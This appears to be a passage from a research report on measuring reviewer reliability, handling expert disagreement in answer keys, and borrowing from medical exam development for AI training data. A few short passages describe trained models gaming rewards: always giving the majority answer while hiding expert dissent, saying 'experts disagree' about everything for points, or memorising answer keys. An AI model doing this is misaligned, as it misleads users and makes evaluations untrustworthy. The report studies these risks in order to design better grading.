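Suppose 10% of the tasks leave out a convention that Ana, Ben and Chloe all take for granted, and all three wrongly approve them. Their accuracies on the other 90% are the same as before. They now agree more often, because they always agree on the flawed 10%.

| Reviewer | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 81% | 90% |
| Ben | 72% | 83% |
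| Chloe | 63% | 74% |

All three estimates are 9 to 11 points too high, and Ben and Chloe look better than they did without the shared mistake. More tasks would only make the company more confident in the wrong figures. To find the problem, it needs experts from outside the group to solve some of the tasks blind.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Real reviewers err more in one direction than the other. A hurried one may approve nearly everything, while a fussy one objects to sound tasks. The standard model that allows for this comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, in which Dawid and Skene (1979) sought to estimate how often doctors made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true entries. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) describes their data as anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery,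 on a four-point scale.

The model describes each reviewer by the share of defective tasks she flags and the share of sound tasks she flags. It also has one figure for the share of all tasks that are defective. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the model's key assumption as independence between reviewers' verdicts once the true answer is fixed. So if a task is defective, knowing Ana's verdict on it must not help predict Ben's.

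The software finds the rates by repeating two steps, usually starting from the majority's verdicts.

1. It treats the current rates as correct and calculates the probability that each task is defective. To do this, it multiplies the overall share of defective tasks by each reviewer's chance of giving the verdict she gave if the task were defective. It does the same for "sound", then scales the two results to add up to one.
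2. It treats those probabilities as correct and recalculates every reviewer's rates and the overall share.

The first step can overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two unnamed categories, which could just as well be defective and sound. Suppose 20% of tasks are defective and the reviewers have these rates:

| Reviewer | Flags among defective tasks | Flags among sound tasks | Verdict on this task |
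|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | 40% | Defective |
| Ben | 65% | 30% | Defective |
| Chloe | 90% | 20% | Sound |

The figure for "defective" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and the figure for "sound" is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The probability that the task is defective is only 11%, even though two of the three reviewers flagged it, because Ana and Ben often flag sound tasks and Chloe rarely misses a defect. In the second step, the task counts as 0.11 of a defective task and 0.89 of a sound one, so Ana's and Ben's flags count mostly as false alarms.

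The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing, a procedure that Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". It always settles on a solution, but Joglekar and colleagues point out that this may not be the best one. Running the procedure from several starting points helps.

Without outside information, the model needs at least three reviewers. Their verdicts on a task can form eight patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers, exactly as many as the model has unknowns. The model will therefore usually fit data from three reviewers almost perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that their mistakes are independent. A fourth reviewer adds enough information for a rough check of that independence.

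With two reviewers, the model has five unknowns but only three numbers to estimate them from, so the company has to add some known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to two raters, both language models, and used 400 human labels to set the model's starting values. A data company could use its audited tasks in the same way.

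### Difficulty and carelessness

Dawid and Skene's model treats all defective tasks as equally easy to catch. GLAD, a model that Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, developed for labelling images, adds difficulty. It sets the chance that a reviewer judges a task correctly at

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)),

where *α* is the reviewer's ability and *β* is how easy the task is. A reviewer with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when *β* is 1, but only 60% of the time when it is 0.2.

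In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD mislabelled 4.5%, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues built the simulation around differences in difficulty, which favoured GLAD. In a test on real photographs, ordinary online workers sorted 160 smiles into genuine and polite. GLAD's labels agreed with those of certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote.

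GLAD still can't represent a task that most good reviewers get wrong. In its model, a capable reviewer's accuracy falls towards 50% as a task gets harder, but never below it. If a physics prompt omits a convention, nine in ten physicists may answer it wrongly, and GLAD would then label the task easy and the tenth physicist's answer wrong.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) focuses on careless raters. In the MACE model, a rater either gives the right answer or doesn't try and answers from a personal habit, such as always clicking the first option. On three sets of language tasks from Mechanical Turk, MACE's trust scores correlated with workers' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for workers' average agreement with each other.

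The assumption does little harm for simple language questions, because people who try to answer them usually succeed. It suits expert review less well, because a diligent physicist can check a derivation for an hour and still be wrong. MACE would lower her estimated reliability just as it would for someone who never opened the file. Its confidence score for each answer may be more useful to data companies. In one dataset, leaving out the least certain tenth of the items raised accuracy on the rest from 93% to 95% or 96%, depending on the version. A company could send that tenth to adjudication.

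Careless raters can also be hard to tell from careful ones. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested MACE and two agreement-based filters on two datasets where other checks had already identified the careless raters. One dataset contained ratings of harmful language and the other contained workers' opinions about their jobs, so honest raters could disagree. Most careless raters looked statistically like everyone else, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random. Removing more than about 5% of raters made the average answers less accurate, partly because the filters removed honest raters who disagreed with the majority.

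At a data company, the most likely form of this problem is a reviewer who approves everything. If 90% of tasks are sound, she is right 90% of the time and will agree with most of her colleagues.

### Agreement beyond chance

Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement that two people would reach by luck. If *A* is the share of items on which they agree and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance, chance-corrected agreement is

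(A − C) / (1 − C).

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often each person uses each label, and Krippendorff's alpha calculates it from everyone's labels pooled together. A reviewer who approves everything has a kappa of 0, however often she agrees with others.

Percent agreement and alpha can differ widely. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), two people looked for fatal flaws in 146 benchmark questions written by language models. They agreed on 97.3% of the questions, but alpha was only 0.32. The published figures imply that both people flagged one question, only one of them flagged another four, and neither flagged the remaining 141. Nearly all their agreement was therefore on questions that neither flagged, and they agreed on only one of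 the five that at least one of them flagged.

The alpha of 0.32 is very uncertain. It would have risen to 0.56 if one person had changed a single verdict to match the other's flag, and fallen to about zero if one of them had withdrawn the flag they shared. A company needs a sample with many more than five suspected defects to judge whether reviewers can recognise them.

Chance-corrected agreement also depends on how common defects are. Two independent reviewers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of tasks. If half the tasks are defective, their kappa is 0.64, but if only 5% are, it is 0.25. A company that required a kappa of 0.6 would reject the same two reviewers because the task writers had produced fewer defective tasks. Passonneau and Carpenter make this point with an example in which kappa falls below zero, but they assume that two people who are each right 90% of the time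 also agree 90% of the time.

A high kappa can mislead too, since two reviewers who make all the same mistakes have a kappa of 1. A manager can also raise average agreement by dismissing whoever agrees least with the rest. As Hovy and colleagues note, the statistic gives the manager no basis for deciding when to stop, and agreement is trivially perfect when only one person is left.

### What an ordinary review log can support

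Data companies already have thousands of review records that they could feed into one of these models. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports statistics on one such set of records. The benchmark contains 4,027 mathematical problems about wireless communication, which language models generated from research papers. Five doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers screened the candidate problems, scoring each from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark.

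The log has 9,222 entries for 5,205 candidate problems, but 1,496 have no score. In 168 cases the same person had scored the same problem more than once, and in 74 of those the scores conflicted. After cleaning, fewer than half the candidates had scores from two people and, judging from the counts, only one had scores from three. The two scorers agreed on whether to include a problem 64% of the time, for a kappa of 0.16. Li and colleagues conclude that the records document the screening but don't show that it was reliable.

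Some methods can't be used here because no problem has three scores. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) explains that methods based on the joint answers of three raters work poorly when labels are scarce. The simple method at the start of this section needs only pairs of scores, and the pairs can come from different tasks if the company assigns tasks at random. If the five screeners were equally accurate and made independent, symmetric errors, 64% agreement would mean that each was right about 77% of the time.

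That 77% is weak evidence about reliability, though. The screeners were also revising problems, so two scores may refer to different versions of the same problem. Many of the disagreements were between a 2 and a 3, and may have arisen because screeners had different ideas of the pass mark, not because one missed a mistake. A blank could mean that the screener had no opinion, lacked the expertise or forgot.

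A company could keep a better log with little extra work. It could send a random tenth of its tasks to three reviewers, record each reviewer's verdict before they discuss the task, save the exact version of the task they saw, and give them a separate button for "can't judge". For a batch of 1,000 tasks, this would add 200 reviews. With only 100 shared tasks, the estimate for each reviewer would still have a standard error of several percentage points, so the company would have to combine several batches before ranking reviewers.

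### An author's defect rate

These models can't rate authors directly, because each author writes different tasks. A company can instead rate an author by the share of their audited tasks that are defective, but audits are expensive and most authors will have only a few. Suppose every author has a true defect rate of 10% and the company audits ten tasks from each. By luck alone, about seven authors in 100 will have three or more defective tasks, and a manager looking only at the raw figures would mistake them for the worst authors on the project.

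A common solution is to pull small samples towards the average. The company describes what it knows about authors in general with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for unknown percentages. A Beta(2, 18) distribution has an average of 10% and carries as much weight as 20 imaginary audited tasks with two defects. To update it, the company adds the real results:

estimated defect rate = (2 + defects found) / (20 + tasks audited).

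| Tasks audited | Defects found | Raw rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 7% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 17% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 27% |

An author with three defects in ten tasks therefore gets an estimated defect rate of 17%, and her true rate is probably between 6% and 32%. There is an 84% chance that it is above the 10% average. That justifies auditing more of her tasks, but it is weak evidence for dismissing her or cutting her pay.

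The estimate depends on how much defect rates differ between authors. If earlier projects show that nearly all authors have rates close to 10%, a Beta(20, 180) distribution may be more suitable, and the same three defects give an estimate of 11%. If the rates vary widely, a Beta(1, 9) gives 20%. The company should choose the distribution from earlier audits of similar work, since a physicist who writes long derivations will make more mistakes than a colleague who writes short factual questions.

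The audited tasks must also be a random sample of the author's work. Auditing only the tasks that models failed inflates every author's defect rate, especially for authors who write easier tasks. Auditors also miss some defects, so the estimated rates will usually be somewhat low, and an author whose work goes to a lenient auditor will look more reliable than she is.

For tasks with short answers, blind solves are another way to rate an author. Two experts separately solve a sample of the author's tasks. When many wrong answers are possible, two people rarely make the same mistake by chance, so they agree about as often as both are right. If the author's key matches one solver's answers on 72% of tasks and the other's on 63%, and the solvers match each other on 56%, the accuracy of the author's keys is √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56), or 90%. Shared mistakes distort this calculation in the same way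 as before.

Scale AI's public account of how it assesses contributors doesn't mention estimating a defect rate for each author. A buyer would learn more from that rate than from Scale AI's checks for AI-written text and odd behaviour.

### Seeded tasks

A company can create a partial answer key by seeding a reviewer's queue with some tasks it knows are defective and some it knows are sound, then counting how many of each she flags. This measures her accuracy without comparing her with colleagues who may share her blind spots.

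It also lets the company correct her results on ordinary tasks. If *s* is the share of seeded defects she catches, *u* is the share of sound tasks she wrongly flags, and *f* is the share of ordinary tasks she flags, the defect rate among the ordinary tasks is about

(f − u) / (s − u).

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded defects, wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks, and flags 16% of ordinary tasks. The estimated defect rate among the ordinary tasks is (0.16 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10), or 10%. But with only 20 seeded defects, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The defect rate could then be anywhere from about 8% to 16%, even if the other figures were exact.

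Joglekar and colleagues point out that experts have to be paid to produce known answers and that workers share these answers with each other, so the company must keep replacing them. Planted errors can be too easy to spot, so it is better to reuse defects that earlier audits found, restoring each task to the version that a reviewer first approved. Reused defects will tend to be the kinds that somebody eventually noticed, and the company must keep them out of the delivered batch.

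Seeded tasks can also improve the statistical models. Whitehill and colleagues fix the verdict on any item whose true label they know, which helps GLAD estimate everything else. Even a few dozen fixed verdicts could reveal that the majority is consistently wrong about one kind of defect, if the seeded tasks include that kind.

### Rewarding honest reports

Estimating reliability is harder if reviewers don't report what they think. Paying them to agree encourages misreporting, because someone who suspects a task is defective but expects her colleague to approve it will earn more by approving it too. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a solution they called peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The company uses one reviewer's report to forecast a colleague's, and pays the first reviewer according to how accurate the forecast is.

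Suppose 10% of tasks are defective, and Ana and Ben each flag 80% of the defective tasks and 10% of the sound ones. Ben then has a 43% chance of flagging a task that Ana flags, and a 12% chance of flagging one she approves. The company uses the percentage that matches Ana's report as a forecast of Ben's report. It pays her a dollar minus the square of the difference between the forecast and Ben's actual report, counting a flag as 1 and an approval as 0.

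| What Ana thinks | Average pay for an honest report | Average pay for a false one |
|---|---|---|
| The task is defective | 75 cents | 66 cents |
| The task is sound | 90 cents | 80 cents |

Ana earns the most by being honest, even when she expects Ben to disagree, but only if Ben is honest too. If both approve everything without reading it, each earns 99 cents a task, compared with an average of 87 cents for honest work.

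*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction in a repeated game on Mechanical Turk. Players paid by peer prediction tended to settle on reports that carried no information, whereas players on a fixed payment were mostly honest. Later versions of peer prediction make blind agreement less profitable, usually by comparing reports across several tasks. For a data company, mixing in seeded tasks is a simpler protection, because a reviewer who approves everything will fail them.

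Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) takes a different approach. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share / predicted share).

If 30% of reviewers flag a rubric as ambiguous but the group predicted 15%, everyone who flagged it gains points. Reviewers also earn points for accurate predictions. The method assumes that people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do. An honest reviewer should therefore expect the group to underestimate how many people share her view, so she should expect to score best by reporting her true opinion.

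Experiments with the truth serum have been more encouraging. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists and promised some of them a larger donation to charity if the truth serum scored their answers as more honest. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The truth serum was also among the most effective incentives in Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment on judging websites. However, people may become more careful or candid just from hearing that a scoring system rewards honesty, so neither result shows that the formula itself was responsible.

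The scoring needs many answers to each question, and few companies would pay 20 experts to review one task. It could still work for questions about a whole project, such as whether the instructions reward padding. But it rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so a group that sincerely shares a false belief will score well.

People's predictions of how others will answer can help even when most people are wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy, in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it isn't the most popular. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes. Those who know it isn't expect to be outnumbered, so "no" gets more votes than predicted. Similarly, a physicist who notices that a task is missing a convention knows that most of her colleagues will overlook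 it. A review form could ask how many colleagues would agree with the verdict. If a reviewer flags a task but expects to be alone in doing so, it may be worth sending to an adjudicator.

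## When is expert disagreement legitimate, and what should a grader do with it?

Two competent experts can study the same task and reach different, defensible answers, so an adjudicator who looks for a mistake may not find one. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues, 2018) describes such disagreements as apparently faultless, meaning that neither side seems to make an obvious error, and both are equally well informed and have the same evidence. If the answer key accepts only one of these answers, training penalizes good work that reaches the other. A data company therefore needs to know why its experts disagree before it decides how to grade the task.

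### Why experts differ

| Reason | Example | What happens when the experts compare reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | An eye doctor overlooks a tiny bulge in a blood vessel | She sees it once a colleague points it out, and changes her answer |
| An ambiguous prompt | A contract question doesn't say which side the user is on | The experts find that they answered different questions, and agree once the prompt names the side |
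| Different schools or jurisdictions | Two lawyers apply the laws of different countries | Each can work out the other's answer from the other's rules |
| Unsettled evidence | Two analysts forecast a young company's growth | They agree on the known facts and on what future result would prove one of them right, but still differ |
| Values or taste | Two lawyers see the same risk in a contract, but only one would advise signing | They expect the same consequences and still differ |

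A company can run most of these tests with a short form. Each expert writes down an answer, the assumptions behind it and the main reason for it, then reads the other expert's form. The company then asks whether either expert wants to change their answer, whether they both read the prompt the same way, and what evidence would change their minds.

Taste causes more disagreement than one might expect. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of chatbot responses where annotators disagreed about which was better. In samples from two datasets, length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, while errors contributed to only 14% and 24%. These were mostly everyday requests, so taste probably matters less in a physics problem, but someone writing a rubric for a legal memo still has to decide what length is appropriate.

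### Do experts converge?

Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, tested what happens when experts see each other's reasons. They asked 36 sleep technologists, in panels of three, to classify 30-second stretches of overnight recordings as wakefulness or one of four stages of sleep. The panels split on 4,543 of 10,349 stretches, or 44%. The technologists then took turns reviewing the disputed stretches. Each saw the others' answers and reasons, then gave a new answer with a reason based on the official guidelines. After three rounds, the panels still disagreed on 37% of the disputed stretches.

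Agreement reached this way doesn't prove the answer is right, because people also give in when they are tired or outnumbered. When the researchers first tried discussions in person, the most dominant experts sometimes swayed the others, so the main study hid everyone's identity. A lasting split doesn't prove that both sides are reasonable, either. Splits were most likely to last when the technologists disagreed about whether a feature, such as slow brain waves, was present in the recording. In those cases, at least one of them may have been misreading the signal.

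The experts' reasons are therefore more useful than a count of the disputes they settle. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade photographs for diabetic eye disease and discuss every photograph on which they differed. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a specialist looked for the cause whenever the majority verdict of this second group differed from the specialists' consensus. Of 193 such cases, 36% came from missed bulges in blood vessels and 20% from artifacts in the image, such as dust on the lens. But the retina specialists had also been using different rules. For one complication, some recommended referral if fatty deposits lay within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, while the limit in the study's protocol was one. Many of their early disagreements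 disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions.

A vote would have been a poor substitute for that discussion, because the specialists' majority verdict beforehand had identified only 88.1% of the cases they later agreed were moderate or worse.

Discussion doesn't settle every disagreement, though. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, two graders reached a kappa of about 0.9 on the severity of eye disease after eight consensus meetings, but their agreement on how much of the retina had lost its blood supply was only moderate, at 0.49. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two specialists differed on 12 gum disease cases and settled five by discussion. A third specialist decided the other seven from written summaries, without the X-rays, so those labels came from someone who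 had seen less evidence than the two who disagreed.

### How often do qualified people agree?

In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, physicians judged whether a model's response met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, and their chance-corrected agreement is a little under 0.4.

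Leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few outliers were not the cause. Missing information mattered more. Physicians had separately labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself. Perhaps graders could agree in those last cases that a good response should admit that nobody knows. However, these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fixing every incomplete or ambiguous prompt would still leave most of it.

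Graders in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, compared a model's deliverable with a human expert's without being told which was which. Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between experts and 66% between experts and an automated grader. A tie from one grader and a win from the other counts as half an agreement, so the 71% isn't the share of identical verdicts. Two people choosing at random among win, tie and loss would score 56% on this measure. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. A developer should therefore expect more disputes about grading as its model improves.

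Experts agree more readily on a rubric than on how to apply it. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,100 law and finance tasks from Scale AI. Independent experts who read the finished rubrics accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. But when pairs of experts used the rubrics to grade responses to 101 tasks, their average kappa was 0.589. Two lawyers can both want a memo to "explain the main risk clearly" and disagree about whether a particular memo does.

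Detailed criteria can help graders agree. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, graders' scores under a detailed rubric had a correlation of 0.986. This shows that they ranked the work alike, but they may not have given the same scores, because the correlation would be just as high if one grader always gave ten points less than another. Most of their remaining disagreements were about whether someone else could check and maintain the spreadsheet, and few were about whether a number was correct.

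The widest disagreement appears when professionals do the work themselves instead of grading it. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) took financial models that different analysts had built for the same company and graded each model using another as the answer key. The median score across 108 comparisons was 0.33 out of 1. Even when the permitted margins of error were four times as wide, a third of the comparisons scored below 0.70. Some analysts had used different years' accounts, but the median was also 0.33 among those who had used the same year's.

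| Quantity | Comparisons in which the two analysts agreed |
|---|---|
| Risk-free interest rate | 66% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% |
| Extra return that investors expect from shares | 42% |
| Tax rate | 32% |
| Share price implied by the model | 24% |
| Company's cost of capital | 13% |

Analysts can look up the risk-free rate, but they have to estimate a company's cost of capital from several other uncertain figures.

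Professionals disagree about as much when no AI is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance on breast biopsies, but only 48% on borderline ones. In another study they cite, a pathologist who saw the same borderline biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. In *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care*, physicians reviewed hospital records for harm caused by treatment. The share of records in which a physician found at least slight evidence of harm ranged from 9.9% to 43.7%, even after the researchers adjusted the figures to make them comparable. The physicians agreed most about wound infections and least about harm from a missed diagnosis or a lack of treatment.

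The repeated biopsies suggest that a data company could also ask an expert the same question again a month later. An expert whose answer changes probably doesn't hold a firm view that the grader needs to respect.

### What disagreement does to an answer key

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. Experts agree on 70 and split 60 to 40 on the other 30, and one randomly chosen expert writes the answer key for each question. A model that always gives the majority answer gets the first 70 right and matches the key on an average of 18 of the other 30, so it scores 88% on average. A model that gives the minority answer on those 30 averages 82%.

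With only 30 contested questions, luck could easily move the first model's score anywhere between 83% and 93%. That model would rarely reach 95% by luck, so a model that scored 95% might have memorised the answer keys or learned the authors' opinions.

Asking more experts to write each key helps, but slowly. If three experts vote on every key, the majority-following model still averages 89%, because at least two of the three will often come from the minority. With 15 experts it averages 94%, but few companies would pay 15 experts to answer one question.

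When the answer key comes from an expert in the minority, training pushes the model away from the answer most experts prefer. Suppose five of eight attempts give the majority answer and three match the key. By the weighting formula in the first section, the five get a weight of −0.77 and the three get +1.29. Over many similar disputes, though, the majority answer gets a higher average reward, even if experts split 51 to 49. The model can therefore learn to give the majority answer every time, without mentioning that a large minority of specialists would object.

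### Dropping contested tasks

The simplest response is to delete any task that experts can't agree on. This spares the company long arguments and removes many ambiguous prompts and wrong answer keys, along with the reasonable disputes. The main argument for deletion is that reinforcement learning needs a definite reward. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a mathematics model trained on incorrect keys was 8.5–10.0% less accurate than one trained on correct keys. Training on incorrect keys worked no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box.

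Some models are less sensitive. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a Qwen model tolerated up to 70% corrupted answer keys in mathematics and science, while a Llama model got worse at 50%. Both papers studied wrong keys for questions with known answers, so they are better evidence for correcting mistakes than for avoiding reasonable disputes.

Other researchers think disagreement is worth keeping as data. Aroyo and Welty, in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), challenge the assumption that every item has one true label, and trace disagreement to ambiguous content, vague guidelines and differences between annotators. Plank, in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. She distinguishes variation from error, such as a lapse of attention, and cites evidence that training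 only on items with high agreement can make a model worse. She wants datasets to include every annotator's answer, not just the majority's.

A training algorithm needs a definite score for each response, but the score doesn't have to come from a single correct answer. It can also measure how well the response describes what experts think.

A company can also drop only the disputed attempts instead of the whole task. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a rule for grading by two AI judges. If they differ strongly about one attempt, the software replaces that attempt's score with the average of the undisputed ones. This gives the attempt a weight of zero, while the model still learns from the others. The same rule would work with two experts, but it may discard the most interesting attempts.

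A company should keep on file anything it removes from training. Zhai and colleagues labelled each of their 689 uncertain HLE questions with the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it, so a suitable specialist could still make some of them usable.

### Adding the missing condition

If experts disagree because the prompt is incomplete, its author can usually add a sentence. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged authors to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, partly to make the rubrics less subjective. For *LexRubric*, legal experts agreed on common standards for recurring procedural requirements before anyone wrote a rubric. Clarifying the prompt is the easiest remedy for ambiguity, and it often works for differences between schools of thought too, because the prompt can name the rule to follow. It doesn't resolve a disagreement between two lawyers about how much risk a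 client should accept.

Adding the missing facts to a prompt also makes the task less realistic. Clients leave things out, and a good lawyer notices and asks. If every training prompt is complete, the model gets no practice at asking. The company could keep complete and incomplete versions of some tasks and, in the incomplete version, reward the model for asking about the missing fact or for giving an answer under each assumption. This needs care, since the HealthBench cases about seeking more context had the highest disagreement rate, at 30.0%.

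### Accepting several answers

When two conventions are both legitimate, the answer key can list the answer under each. Lee and colleagues note that in finance the right standard varies by institution, since each has its own compliance rules and definition of materiality. Accepting several answers avoids penalizing someone for following a different convention. But it also makes lucky guesses more likely, and an author can use it to avoid admitting that the prompt was vague.

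For estimates, the answer key can be a range. Lu and colleagues check the arithmetic and the balance sheet exactly, but accept any cost of capital within a band. They start from the original analyst's figure, widen it by 3.74 percentage points to allow for the differences they found between analysts, and cut off anything outside the usual range for the industry. A value just outside the band earns partial credit.

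A band this wide will accept some careless estimates, and it reflects what analysts do, which may not be what they should do. But the overall scores separated levels of skill, with senior analysts averaging 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. Grading isn't too lenient if experienced people score much higher than beginners, and a data company could run the same check on any rubric that accepts more than one answer.

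### Scoring by the share of experts

Another option is to give each answer a score equal to the share of experts who chose it. If they split 60–40, the majority answer earns 0.6 and the minority answer 0.4. This is fairer than using a single expert's key and depends less on luck. But the majority answer still earns the most, so the model isn't rewarded for mentioning the dispute.

The standard training formula also gives a narrow majority the same weight as a unanimous one. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is small when the scores are close together. If five attempts score 0.6 and three score 0.4, their weights are +0.77 and −1.29, the same as if they had scored 1 and 0. A developer that wants close disputes to count for less has to remove that division or reduce the weight of the whole task.

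Measuring the shares takes about 100 experts if the goal is to tell a 60–40 split from an even one with reasonable confidence. Models could predict the shares, but untrained model graders do this badly. In *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), a model grader's average error in predicting individual human ratings fell from 0.989 to 0.466 after the researchers adjusted its predictions using human ratings. Averages can also mislead. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings often form separate clusters. If half of the experts give a memo 1 out of 5 and the rest give it 5, the average is 3, a score that no expert gave.

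### Rewarding an accurate account of the dispute

The grader can instead reward the model for describing the disagreement correctly. In the simplest version, the prompt asks what share of specialists would choose each answer, and the reward is

1 − (stated share − actual share)².

If 60% of specialists favour an answer, a model that outputs 60% scores 1, and one that outputs 100% scores 0.84. The method also works with one expert per task. If that expert's answer counts as 1 or 0, a model that outputs 60% averages 0.76 over many such tasks, while one that always outputs 100% averages 0.60. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses rewards of this type to train AI graders to predict how many people prefer each of two responses.

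A written account is harder to grade. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train models to cover a range of views on social and moral questions. The software matches each view in a response with at most one view on a reference list, rewards the share of the list covered, and gives less reward for repetition. A small model trained this way scored 78.9% on a test of coverage, compared with 31.5% when the researchers only told it to give several perspectives.

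This reward ignores how many people hold each view and how good their reasons are. If a company applied it to medicine, a model could earn points by giving a fringe theory the same space as the standard treatment. It could also learn to say "experts disagree" about everything, which would be safe but useless. The company can discourage this by mixing in settled questions and deducting points when the model presents them as open.

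The hospital in the contract task also needs a recommendation, not just a survey of legal opinion. If lawyers disagree about whether to accept the cap with extra insurance or insist on removing it, the rubric could give four points for explaining the best argument on each side and four for recommending one course that suits this hospital. The grader wouldn't have to decide which group of lawyers was right.

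### What training loses without contested tasks

A model trained only on questions with one answer may get worse at noticing when people disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models, which were trained on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base. The models predicted how people would split over hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot responses. The reasoning model's predictions were closer to the real split in only 18% of comparisons on the most divisive items, but in 62% on a random sample, so the weakness seems to lie mainly in sharp disputes. The two groups of models also differed in other parts of their training, so checkable answers may not be the whole cause.

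The larger loss is practice in judgement. If a company kept only the financial quantities on which analysts agreed at least half the time, it would keep the risk-free rate and lose revenue forecasts, the cost of capital and the share price, which clients hire analysts to estimate. These estimates are also what AI models most need to practise. All 24 AI agents that Lu and colleagues tested were better at building a financial model than at choosing its assumptions. The median gap was 26 points, compared with 3.6 points for senior analysts.

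## What can AI task writing take from professional test development?

Exam boards have managed fallible expert authors for much longer than data companies have. American medical graduates must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to get a licence, so bad questions can keep a competent doctor out of the profession. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps run the exam, therefore has experts approve each new question and also tries it on hundreds of candidates before it counts towards anyone's score.

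### The life of an exam question

Staff start from a blueprint of the topics and skills the exam should cover and look for areas where they are short of questions. According to *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009), new writers attended a workshop lasting several days, then wrote about 50 questions a year in their own field for a small honorarium. More than 300 experts served on the exam's committees at the time. More than 400 experts now develop questions for NBME's assessments (NBME, 2026).

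Suppose a neurologist writes an exam question about a 32-year-old man who had a cold ten days ago and has been getting weaker for four days. Candidates must pick the most likely of five diagnoses. (This is a sample question from NBME's writing guide, and the answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.) A staff editor clarifies the wording, removes accidental clues and sends the question back to the neurologist, who confirms the answer. She then reads it aloud at a three-day committee meeting, where her colleagues accept, rewrite or delete it.

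Committees accept at least 90% of the questions they review, but NBME first tries each accepted question in real exams, unscored, until at least 200 candidates have answered it. Candidates can't tell which questions are on trial, so they have no reason to try less hard on them. A second committee then reviews the question and its results, and can admit it to the scored exam, order another trial, send it back for revision or delete it. Admitted questions come up for review every three years, and the committee retires any that are out of date.

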